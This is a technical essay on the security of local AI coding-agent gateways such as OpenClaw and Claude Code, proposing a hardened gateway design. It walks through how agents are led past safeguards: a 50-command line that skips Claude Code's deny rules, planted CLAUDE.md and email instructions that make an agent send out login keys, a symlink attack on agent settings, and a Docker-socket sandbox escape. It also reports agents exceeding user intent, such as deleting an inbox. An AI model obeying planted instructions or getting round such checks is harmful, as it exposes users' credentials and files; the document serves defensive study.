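Excluding Downloads from the trusted folders would stop this route, but it would not protect a developer who opens an attacker's project in another trusted folder, because the list does not identify who wrote the files. Google Cloud describes a project, presented as a coding challenge, with a settings file designed to make the developer's computer download and run an attacker's code. Google's threat analysts linked the file to an attacker they were already tracking, so the risk exists outside laboratory tests.

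### Deny rules and the fifty-first command

Claude Code also lets users set rules for individual commands. An allow rule lets a command run without approval, an ask rule requires approval each time, and a deny rule blocks the command. According to Anthropic, Claude Code evaluates deny rules first, so a deny rule should apply even if another rule allows the same command.

One line in a terminal can join several commands, and Claude Code checked each of them against the user's rules. On 2 April 2026 the security company Adversa AI reported an exception it had found in leaked source code. If a line contained more than 50 commands, Claude Code skipped these checks and asked the user whether to run the whole line.

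Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (2026) describes a test of a deny rule that the researchers wrote for curl, a program that sends and receives data over the web. Claude Code blocked curl when it was the only command. When the researchers put 50 commands that do nothing in front of it, Claude Code displayed a message that there were "too many to safety-check individually" and asked whether to proceed. If the user agreed, curl ran.

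An attacker could get around Claude Code's deny rules with a project's CLAUDE.md file that lists 50 ordinary build steps, followed by a command that sends out the user's login keys. A developer who asked Claude Code to build the project would see a request for approval, but it would not show that a deny rule should have blocked the last command.

Anthropic's developers had introduced the limit because checking very long commands froze the program's interface. According to a comment in the code, legitimate commands rarely have so many parts, and asking the user is a safe default. This was reasonable for commands that a person types, but a model can easily write a longer one if it follows instructions in a planted file. The code also contained a newer component that checked deny rules before giving up on a long command, but the public versions did not use it.

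Adversa overstates parts of its finding. It says Claude Code "silently" ignored the rules and would run a forbidden command "without restriction", but its own test produced a visible warning and a request for approval. It also says the request is approved automatically when Claude Code runs without a user present, which would be more serious, but it describes no test of this. The frozen interface explains the missing checks better than the cost of running the model, which Adversa blames, because Adversa itself describes comparing commands with deny rules as cheap text matching.

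On 4 April Adversa added that Anthropic had "seemingly" fixed the problem in version 2.1.90. Claude Code did not consult the list of forbidden commands at all beyond the limit, so a longer list would have made no difference. Adversa suggested comparing every command with the deny rules first and applying the limit only to the slower checks, or refusing any line too long to check.

Even a deny rule that always works blocks only the command it names. A rule against curl does not stop a short Python script from sending the same data. An allowlist of commands is stricter, but a single approved command can allow many different actions. Adversa's example of a typical configuration allows npm, which developers need to install packages. In Forever's test of Cursor, the hidden instructions used npm to install a package whose installation script started another program. A rule that allows npm would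 let the same installation run without asking the user.

Approving one specific action can fail in a similar way. In a later attack that Adversa calls SymJack, the user approves copying a file to what looks like a harmless location. That location is a symbolic link, a file system entry that redirects elsewhere, and it leads to the agent's own settings. The copied file replaces those settings, and the agent runs the attacker's command the next time it starts. To prevent this, the agent has to find out where the link leads before it asks for approval, and check that the destination has not changed when it copies the file.

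## How these rules compare with other controls

Rate limits and trusted-origin exemptions are two ways to control an agent. A developer can also require proof of identity, ask the user to approve each action, confine the agent to an isolated environment, or give it fewer permissions. These controls have failed in agent products too, though for different reasons and with different consequences for the user.

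### Principles from 1975

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles that security engineers still use. Three of them bear directly on agent gateways:

- **Complete mediation.** The system checks every access to every object.
- **Fail-safe defaults.** The system refuses access unless a rule permits it. A mistake then tends to shut out someone who should have access, and that person complains.
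- **Least privilege.** Each program and user has only the permissions the job requires.

A trusted-origin exemption deliberately breaks complete mediation by skipping some check for certain callers. It also lets in any caller that the system mistakes for a trusted one. In the ClawJacked attack, OpenClaw's gateway treated a web page as a local program and let it in, and the owner saw nothing unusual. Rate limits have a milder form of this weakness, since they allow every attempt until the count reaches the cap, and each failed attempt the limiter doesn't count gives the attacker another guess.

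Many agents lack least privilege for a different reason. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* that add-ons for OpenClaw and similar agents receive the agent's full permissions as soon as they load.

NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207, 2020) states that network location alone does not imply trust, so a request from inside an organisation's own network needs the same authentication as one from outside. Location can still be one piece of evidence among several. NIST wrote this for organisations, but the reasoning also applies to traffic within a single laptop, because 127.0.0.1 is a network location too. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives nearly the same advice for local programs, which is to treat anything that listens on localhost like a request from the internet.

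The table compares the controls.

| Control | What it decides on | What an attacker needs | How it tends to fail | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Recent attempts under one key | Time, more keys, or a weak secret | It counts the wrong caller or misses failures | Lockouts, which an attacker can cause |
| Trusted-origin exemption | Where the request comes from | A way to send requests from the approved place | Hostile code runs in the same place as friendly code | Almost none |
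| Strong authentication | Possession of a secret or private key | A copy of it, or a path around the check | Software gives the secret away or does not verify it | Setting up, storing and replacing keys |
| User approval | A person's view of one action | A request that looks routine | The user stops reading, or the prompt is unclear | Frequent interruptions |
| Isolation | What the environment allows any program inside to reach | A gap in the boundary, or something valuable inside it | Wrong settings, or data that leaves by a permitted route | Setup, broken tools, less monitoring |
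| Narrow permissions | Which actions a tool or credential allows | A harmful use of a permitted action | The permission covers more than it seems to | New settings for each new task |

Rate limits, trusted-origin exemptions and authentication apply to the caller. They don't stop prompt injection, because an agent that reads a planted instruction has already passed them. Approval, isolation and narrow permissions apply to what the agent does next, so they can help against both prompt injection and intruders.

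### A stolen token and an unchecked one

A random token prevents guessing, but an attacker may be able to get the token without guessing, as in CVE-2026-25253, which affects OpenClaw before version 2026.1.29. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a victim clicked a crafted link, the browser connected to a gateway the attacker controlled and sent it the authentication token. A rate limiter that counts failed attempts would not have stopped this attack, because the attacker never entered a wrong token.

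A device key resists this kind of theft better because it never leaves the client. An attacker could still relay a fresh challenge from the real gateway to the client and immediately use the signed answer, unless the signature also covers the gateway's address.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes a similar mistake in the agent's own tools. A tool call could name any gateway address, and OpenClaw would connect to it and send the token. Someone who could influence the model's tool calls could steal the token without the owner clicking anything. The attacker could then log in as an operator and get around the approval step by adding programs to the list of those that run without approval. OpenClaw now restricts the address in such tool calls to loopback and the remote gateway in the owner's settings, and it no longer lets callers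 change the approval list by this route.

Authentication can also fail because the program never checks the secret. OSV's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026) covers a flaw in OpenClaw before version 2026.2.2. The gateway normally required each client to prove its device identity, but it waived this for clients that supplied the shared token. It granted the waiver to any request with a non-empty token, before comparing that token with the real one.

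Even with the flaw, a wrong token would usually have blocked the login. Averlon's *GHSA-rv39-79c4-7459* explains that the flaw mattered when the gateway accepted a connection based on the caller's Tailscale identity, without validating the shared secret. The caller could then get in with an invented token and no approved device. Since version 2026.2.2, a client can skip the device check only with a validated token or password.

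OSV scores the flaw at 9.8 and Averlon at 9.3, both critical. The maintainers advise letting only trusted people reach the gateway, which typically leaves nobody to exploit the flaw. A critical score seems too high for an owner who is alone on a Tailscale network. It is easier to defend when a whole company shares the network, because being able to connect should not by itself give someone permission to command the agent.

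### How closely people read the prompts

User approval could in principle stop a harmful action no matter who caused it. The best data on how it works in practice come from Anthropic, which now sells an automated replacement and so has an interest in the result.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. These rates alone do not prove that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe and a careful user would have approved them too.

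In an experiment described in the August post, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, during each session, changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier, which replaces the user in auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused six commands that the classifier allowed.

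The testers' own files were not at risk, so people may well be more careful on their own machines. That would not easily explain why refusals fell as prompts accumulated, although testers may also have been tired or eager to finish late in a long session.

The comparison also uses obviously dangerous commands, which favors a classifier. An earlier version of the classifier missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic acknowledged that someone who reviews every action carefully could be worse off switching to it.

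Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans probably appear less often than shell commands and are easier to understand.

Academic studies have also found problems with user review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports and found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information; some reports involved both. For example, a prompt to run a project's setup script looks routine but does not show what the script contains. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner described clicking through repeated prompts, another sometimes bypassed them altogether, and others decided case by case.

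Approval is therefore weakest when the agent asks for it often. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had used the mode that bypasses permissions or told it to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Tests of human approval that leave out the human can overstate how well it works. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) ran 47 attack scenarios against OpenClaw. OpenClaw's built-in defences stopped between 17% and 83% of them, depending on the model, and an added approval layer raised the best result to 91.5%. But the researchers left tests with real operators to future work, so the 91.5% figure does not account for people who approve requests out of habit.

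### What a sandbox changes

Isolation works whether or not anyone is paying attention. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox for a coding agent needs to restrict both file and network access. Without network restrictions, the agent can send out any secret it can read, and without file restrictions, it can alter files outside the sandbox and use them to escape.

In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% because commands that stayed within the sandbox's limits could run without approval. This figure measures convenience rather than attacks prevented, though users may pay more attention to the prompts that remain.

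An internal exercise in February 2026 better shows what isolation is for. A researcher persuaded an Anthropic employee by email to paste a prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to read the employee's cloud login keys and send them to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the keys 24 times. Authentication did not help because the request came from the real user, and little about it would have led the model to refuse it or a classifier to flag it. A sandbox that hid the keys or blocked the address would have stopped the theft.

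Independent tests produced less favourable results. Niu and colleagues planted fake credentials in copies of three agent platforms and ran 406 hostile tasks, counting an attack as successful if the credentials appeared somewhere they should not, such as an outgoing message or a log. With GPT-5.4 as the model, attacks succeeded 70% of the time on OpenClaw and about as often on NemoClaw, a variant that adds process separation. The rate fell to 22% on SeClaw, which adds a sandbox and several other defences, partly because SeClaw leaves out features that the attacks used. With Claude Opus 4.6, the rate was near 22% on all three platforms, so the added defences made almost no difference.

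Separating processes does little if the credentials are on the agent's side of the boundary. The choice of model mattered about as much as the hardening. But malicious plugins run inside the gateway, and on the platforms without hardening, their attacks always succeeded, whatever the model.

A sandbox may also cover less than its user assumes. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but the agent's file tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) still run directly on the host.

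Suwansathit and colleagues found a more basic problem in OpenClaw's optional sandbox, which uses the container program Docker. Containers can be given access to chosen files on the host, and OpenClaw passed these requests to Docker without checking them. An attacker who could change the sandbox settings could give the container access to the socket that programs use to control Docker. The agent could then tell Docker to start a new container with access to the host's whole disk. The fix added a list of forbidden locations.

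Stronger isolation creates more operational problems. Anthropic first ran the whole of Claude Cowork in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and any failure at startup made the product unusable. It later moved the part that communicates with the model out of the virtual machine but kept code execution inside. Companies also found that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. A separate user account is simpler to set up and can keep the agent away from the owner's files, but it doesn't stop the agent from reaching a gateway that trusts local callers.

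### Smaller permissions

Narrow permissions limit the damage even when an attacker fully controls the agent. In the web version of Claude Code, the agent connects to GitHub through a proxy outside the sandbox, using a limited credential instead of the user's GitHub token. The proxy adds the real token only after checking, among other things, that the agent is changing its assigned branch. An attacker could still put bad code in that branch but could not steal the token or alter other projects.

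Anthropic used the same idea to fix Cowork after planted instructions led it to upload files to an attacker's account through an approved domain. The proxy now passes a request to Anthropic's service only if the request carries the session's own token, so an attacker's key no longer works. The company concluded that approving a domain is best thought of as giving permission to use every function available there.

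Permissions are hard to describe precisely. OpenClaw tried to recognise approved commands from their text, and Suwansathit and colleagues count 77 advisories about this mechanism. In one case, a rule blocked a dangerous option of a sorting program but allowed the option's abbreviated form, because the rule's author had not listed every spelling the program accepted.

Writing narrow rules also takes work, which people avoid. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command line had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node.js program to run, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing everything.

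The parts of an AI agent often share the same permissions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* that every part of a local agent, from the code that builds prompts to the code that runs tools, has the full privileges of the user who started it. A fault in any one part can therefore expose everything the user can access.

### How often gateways fail

Suwansathit and colleagues classified 470 security advisories for OpenClaw from between 31 January and 15 April 2026.

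| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share | Critical | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 121 | 25.7% | 7 | 47 |
| Container boundary | 39 | 8.3% | 2 | 14 |

The gateway had the most advisories, and about 45% of them were high or critical. The messaging connections had nearly as many, at 119. The container boundary had 39, a third as many as the gateway, but 41% of them were high or critical. Flaws in isolation code therefore seem about as severe as flaws in gateway code, though 39 advisories are a small basis for comparison.

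The totals depend heavily on what people count. Zhang and colleagues found 602 published advisories by 15 May and used the 446 that concerned the source code. Niu and colleagues cite more than 130 CVE entries for 2026, while Li and colleagues mention more than 100 advisories and at least ten CVEs in roughly the first five months after the project became famous.

The advisory counts also reflect how hard people looked for flaws. A coordinated audit produced the first 73 of the 470 advisories, and another 150 followed in the last twelve days of February, when OpenClaw was among the most talked-about projects in the field. An agent with only five advisories may be safer than OpenClaw, or it may not have been audited. The counts are better evidence of where flaws occur within OpenClaw than of how it compares with other products, and they do not show how often the flaws were exploited.

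### Where a limit still helps

Saltzer and Schroeder also discussed the "work factor", the effort an attacker needs to get past a protection. A rate limit raises the work factor of guessing a secret, which matters only if the secret is weak, as the earlier arithmetic showed. But some secrets have to be weak. Pairing, for example, often uses a short code because people can't comfortably copy a 128-bit token from one screen to another.

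Rate limits also protect against the agent's own mistakes. An agent that got stuck calling a paid service every five seconds, at two cents a call, would make 43,200 calls and spend $864 over a 60-hour weekend. Authentication does not prevent this, because the agent is entitled to make the calls, and a sandbox that allows calls to the service does not limit their number. A cap of 1,000 calls a day would limit the cost to $20 a day.

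A rate limit has to count whatever determines the amount of harm. Anthropic reports that its classifier stopped Claude from killing processes across roughly 2,000 pods, which are groups of programs running on shared servers. A limit of ten pods a minute would have spread the damage over more than three hours, long enough for someone to intervene. A limit of ten commands a minute might have made no difference, because one command can affect every pod.

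Limits can also make an unreliable check more useful. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode stops relying on its classifier after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and then asks the user, or shuts down if no user is present. Suppose each harmful attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier. An agent that kept trying would succeed within 20 attempts about 98% of the time, but an agent stopped after three blocks in a row would succeed only about 43% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so these numbers only illustrate the effect.

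The extra time a rate limit provides helps only if someone learns of the attack. In February, OpenClaw's gateway did not log failed guesses from loopback, so slowing them down would not have alerted the owner. Saltzer and Schroeder considered records of a break-in useful but hard to rely on in a computer, because an intruder who gains control may erase them. An agent that can change its own logs poses the same problem, so the limiter should report repeated failures somewhere the agent cannot edit.

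## Design changes that close the gaps

Most of the gateway flaws came from a check that covered only some callers or routes. The following design avoids many of them by never trusting a caller because of its network address. It suits a gateway that one person runs on one computer, and it combines published recommendations with fixes that developers have already made. Nobody appears to have tested the whole combination.

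### A socket that identifies its caller

The gateway accepts connections in two ways. The command line, the companion app and the owner's scripts use a Unix domain socket, a connection point for programs on the same computer. Browsers and phones cannot use the socket, so they need a network port, which stays closed until the owner opens it. The gateway treats every caller on that port as untrusted, including callers from 127.0.0.1.

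According to Arch Linux's *UNIX(7)*, a Unix socket can have a path in the file system. The gateway puts the socket in a folder that only the owner's account can open, so programs in other accounts cannot connect. The gateway should avoid Linux's "abstract" sockets, which are independent of the file system, because folder permissions do not protect them. Browsers give web page scripts no way to open either kind.

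The gateway also uses the operating system to identify callers. On Linux, it reads the SO_PEERCRED socket option, which gives the process, user and group IDs of the connecting program, as Shaw (2020) explains in *peercred*. The operating system supplies these IDs, known as peer credentials, so a caller cannot forge them as it can an Origin header. The gateway compares the user ID with the owner's and closes the connection if they differ.

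The macOS equivalent is the getpeereid function, which returns the caller's user and group IDs. Apple's manual describes the mechanism as reliable because a program can change the IDs the other side receives only by connecting or listening under a different account.

In *Re: UNIX(7)* (2023), a thread on the netdev mailing list, Alexey Tikhonov reported that Linux did not behave as its manual described when a server started listening as the administrator and then switched to another account. The discrepancy probably matters only to a client that checks the server, and a gateway can avoid it by using the same account throughout.

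The gateway should not rely on the process ID to identify the calling program. Computest Sector 7's *Don't Talk All at Once!* (2023) explains that a macOS program can send a message and immediately start another program under the same process ID, so the check examines the wrong program. The documentation for unix-cred, a Python library, adds that macOS reports the process that last used the socket. A macOS gateway can instead use an audit token, which includes a version number that changes when a new program starts.

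On Windows, a named pipe can have a security descriptor, which lists who may use it. The default descriptor lets everyone read from the pipe, according to Microsoft's *Named Pipe Security and Access Rights*. Other computers can also reach the pipe if Windows' server service is running, according to Microsoft's *Named Pipes*. The gateway therefore needs its own descriptor that admits only the owner's account and refuses network callers. To identify a caller, the gateway can use the function described in Microsoft's *ImpersonateNamedPipeClient function (namedpipeapi.h)* to take on the caller's security context, read the account name, and then switch back.

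A user ID identifies an account but not a program, so callers on the socket still have to authenticate.

### Exact names and authenticated routes

During setup, the gateway generates a random 256-bit secret and stores it in a file that only the owner's account can read. OpenClaw already recommends a command that generates a secret of this length. Its gateway won't start if the secret is blank, a placeholder copied from published examples, or the word "undefined", which can end up in a configuration by mistake.

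In the design, the secret only lets a caller request pairing. Every other command needs a signature from a paired device. This is stricter than OpenClaw's web interface for programs, where anyone with the shared secret has full operator permissions, even if they request fewer.

On the network port, the gateway first compares the Host and Origin headers with exact values, including the port number. It accepts no wildcards, partial matches or "null" origins. A program outside a browser may omit the Origin header, but it still has to sign.

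A developer can add these checks but ship them with defaults that block nothing. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-11624* describes an MCP server that added a list of permitted hosts in version 0.25.0. The list defaults to "*", which accepts every host, and the server prints a warning when it starts. This default keeps existing installations working, but the list protects only owners who read the warning and change the setting.

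An exact origin is also only as trustworthy as the pages served from it. OpenClaw's gateway serves widgets, small web pages that the agent writes, on the same port as the dashboard. Its documentation tells owners to treat widgets as untrusted and not to let them share an origin with privileged pages. The design serves widgets from a second port, so they have a different origin, which is not on the allowlist.

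The gateway authenticates each request before it selects a handler, and a new route requires authentication unless a developer marks it as public. Only the dashboard's static files need to be public, because the browser has to load the login page before anyone can log in.

For a WebSocket, the gateway checks Host and Origin during the handshake, then sends a nonce and accepts only a signed reply. OpenClaw's current signatures cover the nonce, the device and its type, and the requested role and permissions, according to its *Gateway protocol auth*. The design adds the gateway's address to the signed data, so an attacker's server cannot relay the signed reply to the real gateway.

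### Confirming a new device

Setup creates a key pair for the command line and registers it, so the first client does not need automatic approval. Any later client sends the secret and its own public key. The gateway replies with a random six-digit code, which the new device displays, and stores the request for the owner.

The owner sees the request in the terminal or the companion app's own window, with the code, the device's name and the permissions requested. If an attacker's request arrives at the same time, the owner can use the codes to tell which one came from the new device. A paired device that requests wider permissions goes through the same step.

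The gateway accepts approvals only over the local socket. A script in a web page can't connect to that socket or click in the companion app's window. By contrast, Claude's Dispatch feature showed its approval buttons in a page where another extension could click them.

OpenClaw can skip some approval prompts without trusting the caller's location. When a new node connects from a private network, the gateway can log in to that machine over SSH, a protocol for secure remote access, and read the device key stored under the owner's account. According to OpenClaw, the gateway approves the node only if this key exactly matches the one in the request. The feature is on by default, but it covers only new nodes that request no permissions and needs working SSH access between the machines.

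### A limiter without exempt addresses

Nobody can realistically guess a 256-bit secret, but the limiter still protects weaker ones, such as a webhook password that the owner chose. It also reveals that someone is guessing. All routes use the same code:

```
caller_key(connection):
    if the connection came through the local socket:
        return "user " + user ID from the operating system
    address = address at the other end of the connection
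    if address is a listed proxy:
        address = first address in X-Forwarded-For, reading from
                  the right, that is not a listed proxy
        if there is none, or it is a loopback address:
            refuse the connection
    else if the request has a forwarding header:
        refuse the connection
    return "network " + standard form of address

try_secret(connection, secret_id, guess):
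    caller = caller_key(connection)

    in one indivisible step:
        a = places used by this caller for secret_id
            in the last 5 minutes
        b = places used by all callers for secret_id
            since the owner last reset it
        allowed = (a < 10) and (b < 100)
        if allowed: use one place in each count

    if not allowed:
        log(time, caller, secret_id, "blocked")
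        return REFUSED

    if guess matches the stored secret:
        give back both places
        return ACCEPTED

    log(time, caller, secret_id, "wrong")
    return REFUSED
```

In the standard form, an IPv4 address written as IPv6 becomes IPv4 again, other IPv6 addresses keep only their first half, and all loopback addresses share one label. The gateway counts each guess toward the cap before checking it, so guesses sent together cannot exceed the cap. If an error interrupts the check, the guess still counts.

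One caller can make ten guesses at once and ten more every five minutes, so it would reach the overall cap of 100 guesses after 45 minutes. A caller with many addresses could reach the cap immediately but could not exceed it. If the password is equally likely to be any of 10,000 on a list, 100 guesses have a 1% chance of finding it. The chance is higher if the password is a common one.

OpenClaw keeps its counters in memory, and replacing the gateway process clears most of them. The design stores the overall count on disk, because otherwise anyone who could crash the gateway would get another 100 guesses. The log goes to an account that the agent cannot write to. It records the caller but never the guess, because the guess might be the owner's real password with one wrong letter.

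An overall cap would normally let a stranger lock out the owner. Here it disables only the secret, and the owner's devices log in with signatures, which the limiter does not count:

| Event | What stops working | What the owner can still do |
|---|---|---|
| One caller makes ten wrong guesses | That caller's use of the secret, until old failures expire | Use every paired device |
| All callers together make 100 wrong guesses | Pairing new devices with that secret | Use every paired device, and reset the count or replace the secret over the local socket |

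The gateway must verify the signature before it skips the limiter. Otherwise, a fake signature would bypass the limiter, as fake device tokens did in OpenClaw. A separate cap on unfinished connections, such as OpenClaw's 128 per address, limits how much work fake signatures can create for the gateway.

A forgotten script that keeps sending an old secret would still use all 100 places in 45 minutes. The gateway could count each wrong guess only once in the overall total, however often it is repeated, since an attacker learns nothing new from repeating it. To do this, the gateway would have to store a protected fingerprint of each wrong guess.

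Webhooks are harder to protect because an outside messaging service usually has only its secret to identify itself. If 100 wrong guesses disabled that secret, a stranger could block genuine messages. It is better to require a generated secret for each webhook and use the overall count of wrong guesses only to alert the owner. If the service permits only short secrets, the owner has to choose between allowing more guesses and risking interruptions.

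### Limiting an admitted caller

An agent that can run any command under the gateway's account could read the secret, change the settings and approve its own devices. The design therefore runs the agent's tools under a different account, with access only to the folders they need. The socket's user ID check then stops those tools from connecting as the owner.

Browsing happens in a separate container with its own localhost, no access to the gateway's socket, and no stored credentials. Ying and colleagues propose similar temporary containers with restricted network access. They present their design as a theoretical blueprint and do not test it.

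To start a program, a caller sends a name, such as "calendar", and the gateway looks up the program and its arguments in a list that only the owner can change. This goes further than AutoGen Studio's fix, which stores a command on the server but still lets an authenticated client supply it. Microsoft advises developers to treat any tool parameter the model can influence as attacker-controlled.

The owner still has to add programs to the list, and the gateway can show the exact command, including its arguments, when they do. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires software that offers one-click installation of a local server to show the same information and let the user cancel.

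Each paired device also has its own permissions. A phone used for chatting with the agent, for example, doesn't need permission to manage other devices. MCP's guidance is to start with low-risk read access and request more when a task needs it, partly because users may abandon a request with a long list of permissions.

The gateway requires approval for actions the owner cannot undo, such as deleting files without a backup, making payments and sending documents to new recipients. It has to enforce this rule itself, because the model may lose an instruction given in the conversation. Ying and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenClaw deleted a user's entire email inbox after it compressed a long conversation and dropped the user's instruction not to delete any emails.

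Each approval covers one exact command, as in OpenClaw. But OpenClaw describes its approvals as guardrails rather than strong isolation, because they cannot account for every way a program loads more code.

### Tests for missing checks

The most useful test sends a request without credentials to every route and passes only if the server rejects all of them except those for a short list of public files. The test should get its list of routes, including WebSocket routes, from the running server, so that it covers a new route even if the developer forgets to write a test for it.

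The test has to run in every login mode. Turning on any of AutoGen Studio's login options and then trying each route would have revealed the open MCP routes.

Other tests repeat the documented mistakes:

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Valid signature from an unapproved origin, or with the wrong Host header | Refused |
| Approved origin with extra text at the end | Refused |
| Random text in place of a secret or device token | Refused, and a wrong secret counts as a failure |
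| Forwarding header that contains only 127.0.0.1 | Refused |
| Wrong guesses from one address in two spellings | One shared count |
| 200 wrong guesses sent together | No more than ten checked |
| New client with the right secret | A pairing request and no other access |

Each test should also confirm that the refused request had no effect, because a server can return an error after it has started the program. The developers also need to check that a properly paired device can still connect, because a gateway that refuses everybody would pass almost every test in the table.

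### Four attacks against the design

The attacks use a web page that makes guesses, a forged forwarding header, a browsing agent and a compromised trusted site. The last two have two rows each because the result depends on how the attacker uses them.

| Attack | Reach | Identity | Pairing | After entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page that guesses the secret | Passes if the network port is open | **Stops** at the Origin check | | |
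| Remote caller with a forged header | Passes if the owner has exposed the port | **Stops** unless it guesses a weak secret | **Stops** after a lucky guess | |
| Script in a page the agent opens | **Stops** at the container | | | |
| Planted text that the agent follows | Passes | Passes | Passes | **Partly stops** |
| Outside website that the owner trusts | Passes if the port is open | **Stops** at the Origin check | | |
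| Hostile script in the dashboard | Passes | Passes | Passes | **Partly stops** |

If a developer breaks the Origin check, the guessing page still gets at most 100 guesses, and a correct guess produces only a request on the owner's screen.

A caller that sends a forwarding header containing only 127.0.0.1 gains nothing, because the design gives loopback callers no privileges. If the owner's proxy passes headers on unchanged, the caller could still invent a new public address for every guess, but the overall cap would stop it at 100 guesses.

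The container stops a hostile page's script from reaching the gateway, but it does not clean the text the browsing agent sends back. If a summary contains a planted instruction and the main agent follows it, the resulting request comes from an authenticated part of the system. The main agent cannot start an unlisted program, and it needs approval to delete the owner's files, but it can still read files within its permissions and could leak them through a destination the owner has already approved.

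The worst case is a compromise of the dashboard itself. Another browser extension, or a flaw in the page, could allow a script to run there with the correct origin. The browser can store the device's private key so that scripts cannot copy it, but a script in the page can still make the browser sign with it. MCP's guidance describes a similar attack, in which a script steals a web client's token and then uses a local proxy to start commands.

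Such a script could send the agent prompts as if the owner had typed them. Requiring approval in a separate window guards against the most dangerous actions, but the script could still use the agent for anything that doesn't need approval. Owners can avoid this attack by never opening the network port and using the companion app or the command line instead.

### What MCP and OpenClaw require

MCP's documents use "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The comparison is only approximate because they cover servers that provide tools to an agent, while OpenClaw's documentation covers a gateway that sends commands to an agent. The MCP column combines the security guidance with Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), its current rules for servers that use web requests.

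| Point | The design | MCP | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local connection | Socket with a user ID check | Recommends a direct connection without a port, or an access token or restricted socket | Loopback port by default |
| Origin | Exact match | Required check; an invalid origin gets error 403 | Allowlist, which can include a wildcard |
| Host | Exact match | No rule in the transport's security section | Leaves protection against DNS rebinding to the owner's setup |
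| Authentication | Every route except static files | Recommended for all connections | Required by default, but the owner can turn it off |
| New local client | The owner confirms | Not covered | Automatic approval |
| Wrong secrets | Caps per caller and per secret | No cap in these documents | Lockout by address; delays for ordinary local callers |
| Starting programs | Names from the owner's list | Exact command shown for one-click installation | Shell commands run without approval by default |

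MCP's rules recommend authentication but don't require it. This is their weakest point, because a local server can follow every requirement and still accept commands from any program outside a browser.

The missing Host rule matters less now that the July 2026 version has removed the route that accepted GET requests. Clients now send everything by POST, and browsers include the Origin header in POST requests even when a page contacts its own origin. After DNS rebinding, the header would contain the attacker's domain, so a server with an explicit allowlist would refuse the request. A Host check is still worthwhile for any other routes the server has.

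OpenClaw's current rules already stop a web page that tries to guess the secret and a request with a forged loopback header. For someone alone on a laptop with a generated token, the design mainly adds barriers in case one check fails. The design helps more on a shared computer, or when sandboxed programs can reach the network but not the owner's files. OpenClaw says its automatic Tailscale login does not protect against hostile programs on the gateway's machine, and tells owners to require the secret if such programs may run there.

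### Costs and remaining gaps

The main drawback of these changes is inconvenience. The dashboard does not work until the owner opens a port and pairs the browser. A browsing container has none of the owner's logins, so the agent cannot use it to check an account or place an order unless the owner provides a separate, limited login. Every new program needs an entry in the command list, and the owner has more prompts to answer.

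Developers also have to write and test different code for Linux, macOS and Windows. A gateway written for Node.js would probably need an extra component to read peer credentials. The permissions on the socket's folder would keep out other accounts even without that component, so a developer could start with those.

Malware running under the owner's account is the main remaining gap. It has the right user ID, can connect to the socket, and can usually read the command-line tool's private key. Storing the key in hardware stops the malware from copying it, but the malware can still use it unless each signature requires a fingerprint or another physical action. Running the gateway under its own account protects its settings and logs, but the malware can still send commands as the owner. An attacker with administrator access can change all of these controls.

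Forwarding can weaken the socket just as it weakened loopback. If the owner points a forwarder that adds no headers at the socket, every caller arrives with the owner's user ID, and only the device signature keeps strangers out. Callers gain no privileges if the owner points the forwarder at the network port instead.
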